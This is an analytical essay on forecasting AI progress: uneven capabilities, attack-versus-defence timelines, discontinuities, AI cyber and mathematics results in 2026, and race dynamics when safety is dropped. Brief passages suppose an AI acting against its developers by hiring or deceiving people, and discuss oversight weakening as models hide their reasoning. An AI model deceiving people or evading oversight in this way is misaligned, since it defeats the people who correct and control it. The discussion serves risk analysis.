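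The size of a gap also depends on the test's scale. A test on which people score between 40 and 60 will show a big difference between AI systems that are only slightly apart on another test. Without a common unit, nobody can say that an AI is twice as far ahead in mathematics as it is behind in drawing.

Other comparisons don't need a human standard. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 overall but lost to it on software, so their relative strengths must differ. Researchers can also see one ability improve faster than another by testing successive models. Safety planning often depends on whether AI can do a particular thing at all, such as break into a hospital's computers. Being bad at an unrelated task, such as drawing charts, doesn't make that AI less dangerous to the hospital.

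Comparing AI with humans is still the right way to predict which jobs it can take over, because employers designed those jobs for people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business academic Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". That label could easily mislead an employer who needs one worker to do everything in a job. It is more useful as a warning that AI may far exceed human level at some dangerous tasks long before it can do every ordinary one.

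### When attack improves before defence

Uneven progress can be dangerous even if every ability is improving. Suppose AI's skill at attacking computer systems doubles every four months and its skill at defending them doubles every eight, with both starting at 1. If attacks become dangerous when the attacking skill reaches 16, and defenders can cope once the defending skill reaches 16, then attacks become dangerous after 16 months but defenders can't cope until month 32.

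Reaching 16 takes four doublings. Attack therefore passes its threshold after 16 months and defence after 32, which leaves a dangerous gap of 16 months. In general, the time needed is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the threshold, so the gap depends on how far away the threshold is:

| Both thresholds | Attack passes | Defence passes | Length of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Month 8 | Month 16 | 8 months |
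| 16 | Month 16 | Month 32 | 16 months |
| 64 | Month 24 | Month 48 | 24 months |

The same two levels of ability would cause no dangerous period if defence passed its threshold before attack did. In the example, defenders could achieve that if they started at 4 and doubled their skill slightly faster than every eight months. If each doubling took exactly eight months, they would need two doublings and would reach 16 in month 16, just as attack became dangerous. If they still started at 1 but doubled their skill every six months, they would reach 16 in month 24, which would halve the gap.

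Faster progress overall has a mixed effect. If both doubling times were halved, the dangerous gap would shrink from 16 months to eight, but it would open in month 8 instead of month 16, leaving society half the time to prepare.

Attackers may also have to use weaker models than defenders. Mantell and Stewart report that the best *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run, is as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. If attackers in the example had only open-weight models, they would become dangerous in month 22 or 23, and the gap would last nine or ten months. This assumes that companies keep their best models from attackers and that defenders use those models.

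The most doubtful assumption is that the safety threshold is fixed. Defence reaches 16 in month 32, when attack is already at 256. If defenders need to match the attackers' current skill, they fall further behind every month. A fixed threshold makes more sense when a repair works against any attacker, as when a programmer removes a flaw.

Even then, users have to install the repair. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that defenders had already made but that had not yet reached users, so the delay in distribution created an opportunity for attack. The defenders' doubling time would therefore give too hopeful a picture if it measured only how well AI finds and repairs flaws. This is one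 reason some policies put defence first.

### Does the weakest skill limit the whole?

AI's failures reassure many people. They reason that important achievements need many skills, that nothing can make up for a missing one, and that AI's weakest skill therefore limits what it can do.

The claim that important work needs many skills is true of most jobs and of AI research. In its September report, OpenAI says that a failure at any part of the research process can hold back the whole loop, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' time. The claim is less true of causing harm. Exploiting a known browser flaw takes few skills, and AI that is very good at those skills can help an attacker even if it can't manage a month-long project.

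The claim that nothing can replace a skill that AI lacks is even weaker, because people can supply it. If people must still do a tenth of the work, the Baumol effect limits the speed-up to tenfold, but ten times as much research or fraud would be a very large change.

AI can also be extremely useful to criminals before it can commit a crime alone. Suppose a crime takes five skills, and one adult in ten has each of them, independently of the others. Only one adult in 100,000 has all five. If AI supplies four, a person needs only the fifth, so one adult in ten can commit the crime.

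The argument does hold where neither the AI nor its users have the missing skill. A plan that needs rare laboratory skill may fail without it, however good the AI's written instructions are. An AI acting against its developers' wishes might also have no human helpers, so a weakness at long tasks could stop it. But it may be able to hire or deceive people, and its weakness may not last. Genewein and colleagues point out that the tasks still left to people would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

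### Will automated research fill the gaps?

People who expect rapid progress often treat unevenness as temporary. They argue that AI will soon do most AI research and use it to fix AI's remaining weaknesses.

The evidence on whether AI will soon do AI research is mixed. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic figures that show Claude leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request, under supervision, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings.

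AI is much further from choosing which research to do. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote up to August. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it can't. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) already thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. There are signs of change, though. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

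Even a fully automated research department would have to work on the weak domains. Companies have good reason to do so when a weakness stops customers from paying for AI. They have much less reason if the weak domain is a public service with a small budget, or if another improvement in programming would speed up all their other research. Effort can move quickly when priorities change. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's measured contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 per cent from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked.

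The research would also have to succeed, which depends on why a domain lags. If nobody has built a good training environment for accounting, AI programmers can build one. If a domain lags because its goal is vague, researchers first need a way to tell whether a new model has better judgement. Using AI as the judge may not work, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Training on such preferences could reinforce the poor judgement it was meant to correct. If a domain lacks results from physical experiments, somebody still has to run the experiments. Scarce compute could slow all of this work.

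Automated research will therefore probably fill gaps first in digital work with clear results. It may fill others later, but the claim that it will do so soon needs a separate argument for each domain. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* offers a way to track this within AI research itself. It lists more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. If the argument is right, the lowest ratings should start to rise quickly. A higher average would be weaker evidence, because it could come entirely from tasks that AI already does well.

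### The speed of physical technology

The largest gap may open between software and the physical world. Cotra measures takeoff by the pace of physical technology. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she imagines that by 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop this technology, and compares three views of what happens next.

On the fast view, AI that improves its own software becomes vastly superhuman within months. Batteries, materials and spacecraft improve little during that time, but the new AI then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI can't speed itself up that much until machines also automate the physical work of making chips and everything else it depends on, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect AI to speed up science modestly, or think AI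 may only keep it from slowing down.

The case for a modest speed-up starts with the time experiments take. The table shows how many times faster a project goes if AI speeds up the thinking but not the experiments, assuming researchers must finish each experiment before they can plan the next.

| Share of project time spent on experiments | Thinking ten times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
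| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

A software project might resemble the top row, and a long agricultural trial the bottom row. If so, the same AI would improve software several times faster than crops, even if it knew as much about plants as about code.

However, a better scientist may need fewer experiments. If AI in the middle row thinks ten times as fast and also needs only a quarter of the experimental time, the project goes about six times as fast instead of 2.2. AI could achieve this by choosing more informative tests, simulating the poor candidates, or running many experiments side by side. The fast view depends on such savings being enormous across most fields, which nobody has shown. Some delays would remain, such as the time it takes to see whether a medicine is safe after five years of use.

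Genewein and colleagues note that AI's means of acting on the world and legal limits will matter greatly alongside compute. They add that even an AI far beyond human level would not necessarily be able to cure ageing or build whatever it liked from atoms. Regulators could hold back a new drug long after a laboratory had found it, while a company could update its AI model the day it found an improvement.

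The speed of physical technology also affects how much power a lead in AI would bring. Cotra argues that if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. If factories and experiments limited weapons development to a few times its old pace, the same six months would become a lead of only a year or two. On the slow view, governments that watch factories and new machines for warning would have some time to react, because physical changes would appear before AI could do all of science. On the fast view, they would see little until AI was already far beyond human ability.

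## Discontinuous progress: what counts as a jump and what could cause one

Governments that watch factories and new machines for warning signs rely on a delay between one stage of AI progress and the next. A *discontinuity*, a jump well above the previous trend on a stated measure, could take AI through several stages at once. Progress can also be fast without a discontinuity, since AI that speeds up its own development can follow a smooth curve throughout.

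### Measuring a jump

Researchers usually measure a discontinuity by how long the extra gain would have taken at the old rate. Suppose AI's score on some test has doubled every four months. Four months after its last model, a developer releases a new one, which should score twice as high but in fact scores eight times as high. The excess is a factor of four, or two doublings, and two doublings used to take eight months. The new model is therefore eight months ahead of trend. For any trend that doubles at a steady rate:

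size of jump = doubling time × log₂(actual score ÷ expected score)

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies, gives an example of a discontinuity in a linear trend. A record has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

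The size of a jump depends on which trend the researcher fits. Suppose scores taken every four months were 100, 200 and 400, and the next is 3,200. If the scores were doubling, the researcher would have expected 800, and the two extra doublings make a jump of eight months. If they were rising in a straight line at the latest rate of 50 points a month, the researcher would have expected 600, and the extra 2,600 points make a jump of 52 months. In a real case, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

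The choice of measure can matter even more. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer argues that the physics of the bomb doesn't fully explain its suddenness, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was also part of the progress. A critic replies that anyone can make a jump disappear by picking a convenient measure and time window. Planners can reduce this problem by choosing a measure that suits their decision before they see the result.

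Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the time between releases. If the developer in the first example had released a model every month, each scoring 1.68 times as high as the last, it would have reached the same level after four months. Each model would have been only two months ahead of where the trend from the previous model predicted, and observers would probably have described a period of fast progress. If a developer releases nothing for 16 months and then releases a model that scores 16 times as high as its last one, it is exactly on trend, even though its customers see a large jump.

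### Ability, usefulness and visibility

A smooth rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in usefulness. Suppose a program that translates contracts makes a serious mistake in one contract in ten, and this rate halves every year. A law firm that can accept at most one mistake in 1,000 must check every translation for the first six years. In year 7 the rate falls below the limit, and the firm can stop checking. The program improved no faster that year than in any other, but the cost of using it fell sharply.

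Progress that is gradual inside a company can also look sudden to everyone else if the company publishes its results in batches or keeps its best models to itself.

Governments would need different preparations for each kind of jump. Access to a company's internal test results would give them earlier warning of undisclosed progress. They can estimate when a smooth trend will reach a threshold of usefulness if they know roughly where the threshold is. A jump in ability is the hardest to prepare for, because neither the trend nor access to current models would necessarily give any warning.

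### What could cause a jump

One proposed cause of a jump is the addition of a missing component. An AI that reasons well but forgets what it learned after every task might suddenly become able to do whole jobs once it had a lasting memory. The jump would be large only if a poor memory were nearly useless. Otherwise, developers would probably add a poor memory first and improve it over time, and employers would see gradual progress.

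An algorithmic breakthrough improves something that already works. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, an algorithm that makes training ten times as efficient brings a year of progress at once. Even famous breakthroughs can be modest by this measure. AI Impacts put AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks in 2012, less than ten years ahead of the trend, though it had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

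Developers can also jump ahead by spending more. At the same tenfold rate, a training run with five times as much compute as the trend predicts yields roughly eight months of progress at once. This kind of jump is easier to foresee, because a company has to obtain the chips first. It's also hard to repeat, since the next model would need another fivefold increase on top of the usual growth.

The last proposed cause is an *overhang*, which is capability that existing resources would already allow but that is not yet in use. It can take several forms:

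| Kind of overhang | What already exists | What could bring it into use |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | More computing power than current software can use well | A more efficient algorithm |
| Knowledge | Published ideas that nobody has combined | AI that can search and combine them |
| Elicitation | A model that can do more than its users get from it | Better tools or instructions, or a larger budget |
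| Restriction | Models or methods that developers hold back | An end to the restriction |

For example, if a new algorithm let an AI researcher run on 100 chips, a company with a million chips could start 10,000 copies at once. AI companies are short of chips, so few are likely to be idle, but a company could quickly move chips from less valuable work.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a small example of an elicitation overhang. The test consists of 68 hard problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. GPT-6 Astra solved two with one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem. The same model solved five with more attempts, larger budgets and changes to the agent setup, but this took over $220,000 of compute, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

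An overhang causes a jump only if people use it up quickly. If users discover a model's hidden abilities one at a time over two years, its measured performance will rise smoothly.

### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky thinks AI could jump far ahead when it is near human level, while Christiano expects mostly smooth progress that becomes extremely fast. They disagree because they differ on a few premises.

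Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence depends on a small number of deep ideas, so a system that acquires the last of them could improve at almost everything at once. Humans, for example, can do physics although evolution never selected them for it. Christiano thinks ability consists of many parts, most of which add only a little. Language models provide some support for both views. They gained many abilities from the same training, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But they gained them over several generations of models, and it is hard to explain their uneven abilities with a single core of intelligence that is either present or absent.

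Christiano also argues that before someone builds AI that does a job very well, someone will build AI that does it slightly worse but is already valuable. Yudkowsky answers that a small improvement can have a huge effect at a critical point. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly fewer than one other atom to split, but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one. AI that improves AI could have such a threshold, but it would be easier to see coming than the pile's, because AI already speeds up research when it does only part of the work.

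Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether competition makes jumps less likely. Christiano expects that when many companies are spending heavily to find improvements, few large and easy ones will be left to discover. Yudkowsky doubts that investors are that good at recognising important ideas before they work. As the industry has grown, Christiano's argument has become stronger for ideas that anyone could test cheaply, but it is weaker for very large training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

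Finally, Yudkowsky doubts that smooth curves on familiar measures help to predict the changes that matter. A language model may get steadily better at predicting the next word without anyone knowing when it will be able to break into a computer. Christiano can accept that individual abilities appear suddenly, since his forecast is mainly about broad measures such as economic output. Even if that forecast is right, it offers little reassurance to a government worried about one dangerous ability.

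Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' and have much the same structure. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. If a modest change to a brain made that much difference, a modest change to an AI might too.

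Christiano replies in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so they may be much worse at it than an animal with a brain of that size could be. Many easy improvements therefore remained when conditions began to favour such skills in human ancestors. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, so a model somewhat weaker than a human should be only somewhat less useful than one.

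This reply is convincing for abilities that developers can measure and train, but less so for an ability they have neglected, such as managing a project for months, which could improve quickly once they found a way to train it. Another weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that humans reached the Moon using knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, and no single human could have done it from scratch. Language models already learn much of that knowledge in training, so they can't gain the same advantage again all at once.

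After their 2021 debate, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is weak evidence, and it bears more on how fast AI would improve than on whether it would improve in a sudden jump.

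### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts studied how often progress in other technologies had jumped. Its researchers looked for inventions that people regarded as sudden advances, chose measures of performance with usable historical data, and compared each new record with the earlier trend. They called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equaled at least 100 years. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record fell well outside it.

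| Measure | Event | Jump, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the tallest structure | Eiffel Tower, 1889 | About 10,000 |
| Speed of messages across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 140 |
| Aircraft speed | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 19 |
| Strength of chess programs | None, 1984–2018 | Under 10 |

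The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one large jump. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and these affected 12 of the trends. On average, each trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, so someone following 100 similar trends for a decade would expect to see about one.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, it judges the default chance of any particular large jump to be quite low. It finds the arguments that artificial general intelligence would be an exception uncompelling, but "not decisively so".

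Jumps were much more common in single features of a product than in how well it served its purpose. Eleven of the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had a large jump. None of the six trends closer to a product's purpose, such as the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day, had one. This may be because engineers can push a single feature very far if they sacrifice others. The Eiffel Tower, for example, broke the height record by a huge margin without providing better office space. A benchmark score can also be such a feature if developers tune a model to the test.

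The study is much less informative about jumps of a year or two, because its smallest category starts at ten years. For a score that doubles every four months, ten years is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. AI could therefore show no discontinuity by this standard and still make jumps that leave safety researchers far less time than they had planned for.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index and compared Mythos with a straight-line trend since early 2025. The tests mostly measure the ability to exploit a flaw, for instance by making a program run an attacker's code.

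| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 | 3–13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1–5 |

The trend would otherwise have reached this level in about November. Even the lower end of the interval is above zero, so the index is good evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though the size of the jump is uncertain. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos completed one of these attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. Epoch AI could not include that result in its index because the institute had not published Mythos's average performance on the test.

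Some people saw no jump because they were looking at different evidence. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used tests where both models scored close to the maximum, which hid most of the difference between them.

The model's size may explain much of the gain. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos is not a break in the trend after allowing for its size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models effectively is one. Even if progress is smooth relative to model size, it may still be sudden over time, which matters to defenders because they need time to fix their software.

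It is less clear whether Mythos was an isolated jump or part of a steeper trend. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, says that Claude Opus 4.6 had already made a notable jump in February. Two jumps within about two months would look more like a steeper trend, especially as GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the old trend.

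Mythos may also have crossed a threshold of usefulness. Anthropic found that it could often turn a flaw into an attack that runs any code the attacker chooses, which earlier models could rarely do. Epoch AI expects that if such models were widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

The evidence of a jump in *finding* flaws is weaker. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations to secure their software, and the number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded rose to 142 per cent above its 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so people were searching much harder than before. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's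 abilities. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily tested program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

Much of the rise in recorded flaws may therefore have come from an elicitation overhang, in which earlier models could have found many of them if someone had paid for the search. Mythos did make the results easier to use, because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

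### The solved mathematics problems

In mathematics, the number of solved problems rose much more suddenly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. At the average rate for 1992 to 2025, resolving 32 problems would have taken more than 34 years, so by AI Impacts' method the count is at least 33 years ahead of trend, a moderate discontinuity.

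AI's ability to do mathematics had been rising quickly before then. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recalls that leading models struggled with arithmetic three years earlier. The main steps since 2025 were:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
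| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit distance conjecture |
| June 2026 | The best model scores 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes results on ten open problems |
| October 2026 | OpenAI publishes results on 372 open problems |
| November 2026 | An Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proves the Riemann hypothesis |

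As late as June, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best AI on First Proof fell short of top mathematicians.

A smooth rise in ability could produce most of this pattern, because an open problem is one that people have failed to solve. Suppose mathematicians have solved every problem up to difficulty 10, and 20 open problems remain at each level above that. An AI that starts at level 6 and gains one level every three months will solve no open problems for a year, and then 20 every three months. The count starts to climb suddenly, even though ability rises at a constant rate, because the AI has passed the hardest level people had solved.

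The count before 2026 was small but not zero. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed status from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those changes recorded solutions found years earlier, and many Erdős problems had attracted little attention, so these changes are a poor guide to progress on famous problems.

OpenAI then made the rise look more abrupt by publishing so many results on a single day. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. It classed 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and reported special cases of another 27 per cent. A typical result took about three hours of compute and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, so the company could afford to work through a large backlog. One mathematician, quoted in *100+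 reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), had thought a major result about the Riemann zeta function was "complete science fiction".

The burst of solutions doesn't seem to come from one narrow skill, such as searching for counterexamples, which can settle a problem without much theory. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

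Some of the solutions may have used a knowledge overhang. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, found that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems relied on a technique from his own work and a later paper that extended it. The stated contribution of the zeta function proof is also to make two existing methods compatible. If many open problems need only a new combination of published ideas, an AI that knows the whole literature could solve many of them soon after it learns to combine ideas well.

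There may still have been a jump in ability between June and October. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems in September, and four other models solved none. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release. But the two counts aren't directly comparable. Epoch's test required proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and this can add a great deal of work. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. OpenAI's model didn't face the same requirement or budget, and some of the 17 solutions came from other people or models.

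The test is also too hard to show how quickly earlier models were improving. Four of them scored zero, but they may have differed greatly in ability. Tests that are too easy similarly failed to show the difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce their successes but rarely their failures or costs, and that nobody has compared models systematically on the same problems, so it is unclear when AI first became able to solve them.

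Usefulness has risen much less than the number of solved problems. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. By contrast, Mythos's gain of about seven months in ability had immediate uses in attack and defence.

The evidence best fits a rapid rise in ability that crossed the level of the best mathematicians, followed by a very large release of results. Researchers could test this by giving a series of older models the problems from October, with equal budgets and no access to the solutions. If each model solved somewhat more than the last, a threshold would explain most of the surge. If the older models all failed even with generous budgets and the newest solved hundreds, that would suggest a jump in ability. For now, outsiders can't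 reproduce OpenAI's side of the comparison, because the model is unreleased and the company published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

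## Progress when safety constraints are ignored

A developer could speed up its AI progress by dropping some safety constraints, even without new ideas or more chips. Whether capability would then jump depends on what the constraints do. Research on detecting dishonest AI uses staff time and computing power. A rule against releasing a finished model uses little of either, but it holds back capability that already exists.

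### Safety work that uses resources

Suppose a company devotes a fifth of its research effort to safety and the rest to capability, and its rate of capability progress is proportional to the square root of its capability effort. If it moves everyone to capability research, that effort rises by 25 per cent and progress speeds up by about 12 per cent (√1.25 ≈ 1.12). After a year, the company is about six weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That lead could matter to a close rival, but it is too small to count as a sudden jump in capability.

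The square root corresponds to a λ of 0.5 in the growth equation. With a λ of 0.8, the gain would be 20 per cent. Even a company that had devoted half its effort to safety would speed up by only 41 per cent with a λ of 0.5 and 74 per cent with a λ of 0.8. It could make this change only once, because it would then have no safety staff left to move.

### Models, methods and chips held back

Suppose a company finishes a model, holds it back for six months, then drops its testing rule and releases everything it has. Outsiders see six months of progress in a day, although the company's models are no better than they were the day before.

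Outsiders see AI progress jump when a company suddenly shortens the delay between finishing its models and releasing them. If the delay stays at six months, they see the same curve as insiders, six months later. The size of the jump depends on how fast the company has been moving. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, six hidden months contain a year of progress at the old rate. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain eventually makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so hiding its work for a month would conceal about four years of progress.

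Secrecy may also grow as AI gets better. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain cites its models' dangerous skill at AI research as a reason not to tell the public about them. Because the models are best at research, the public's knowledge of the most advanced AI becomes increasingly out of date.

Developers can also hold back methods. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain replaces an AI that speeds up its research 70-fold with one that speeds it up only 20-fold but whose reasoning people can read. If OpenBrain later went back to the old design, its research would speed up 3.5-fold almost at once. These numbers are fictional, but they illustrate how a design limit can affect the pace of research far more than a safety budget does.

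A pause in development can hold back progress in a similar way if companies keep buying chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on chips 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together, these raise effective compute about 11-fold a year. Suppose governments ban large training runs for a year, and companies afterwards use the same share of their chips for training as before:

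| What continues during the pause | Rise in effective compute when it ends | Months of normal progress available | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | 12 months |
| Chips get cheaper | 1.5 times | 2.0 | 10.0 months |
| Chips get cheaper and spending grows | 3.75 times | 6.6 | 5.4 months |
| All of this, plus research on algorithms | 11.25 times | 12 | None |

In the third row, the pause still delays AI by more than five months, but developers can then make over six months of progress in a single training run. AI would be no more capable than if nobody had paused, so a researcher who fitted a trend to the whole decade would find no jump. But safety researchers would have missed the chance to study the models that would otherwise have come in between.

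Critics of pauses add that time spent studying highly capable models is more useful than time spent waiting for them. This is a good argument against a pause that lets chips pile up, but a weaker one against a pause that also limits chips or that ends gradually, with developers training and testing several models of increasing size instead of using all the new chips at once.

### Handing research to AI without checking it

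Human checks slow a project only slightly when people do the research, but they slow it greatly when AI does the research much faster. Suppose a project takes people nine weeks of research and one week of checking. If they skip the checks, they finish 11 per cent faster. If AI does the research 50 times as fast, the research takes little more than a day, while the checks still take a week. Skipping the checks would then make the project 6.6 times as fast.

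Faster research also produces better AI researchers, so the gain could compound through the feedback loop in the growth equation. This is the most plausible way for ignoring safety constraints to cause very rapid progress. Inside the company, progress would probably look like a steepening curve, because each round of research still takes time. Outsiders could see a sudden jump if the company kept its results secret.

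A shortage of compute for experiments would limit how much automated researchers could speed up AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its best AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but the project estimates that they would speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold.

A company could try to keep up its speed by having AI do the checking. The checking AI would need to be trustworthy and able to follow the work. Models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how human oversight could weaken as AI advances.

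### A model of a race

A 12 per cent gain seems a poor reason to risk a disaster, but it could decide a close race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They made these assumptions:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
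- The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, from 0 to 1, measures enmity. At 0, teams don't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. This rarely changes who wins if μ is 10, because most teams then differ by more than one point in capability, but it often does if μ is 1.

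Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when:

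s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, *s* is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

The result changes if every team knows every team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta) and chooses safety level *s*. To win, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below *s*, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

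In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take more risks than strong ones, but the most capable team still wins. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
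| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity and a higher μ each always reduce the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to gamble on safety.

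### Why information makes the race more dangerous

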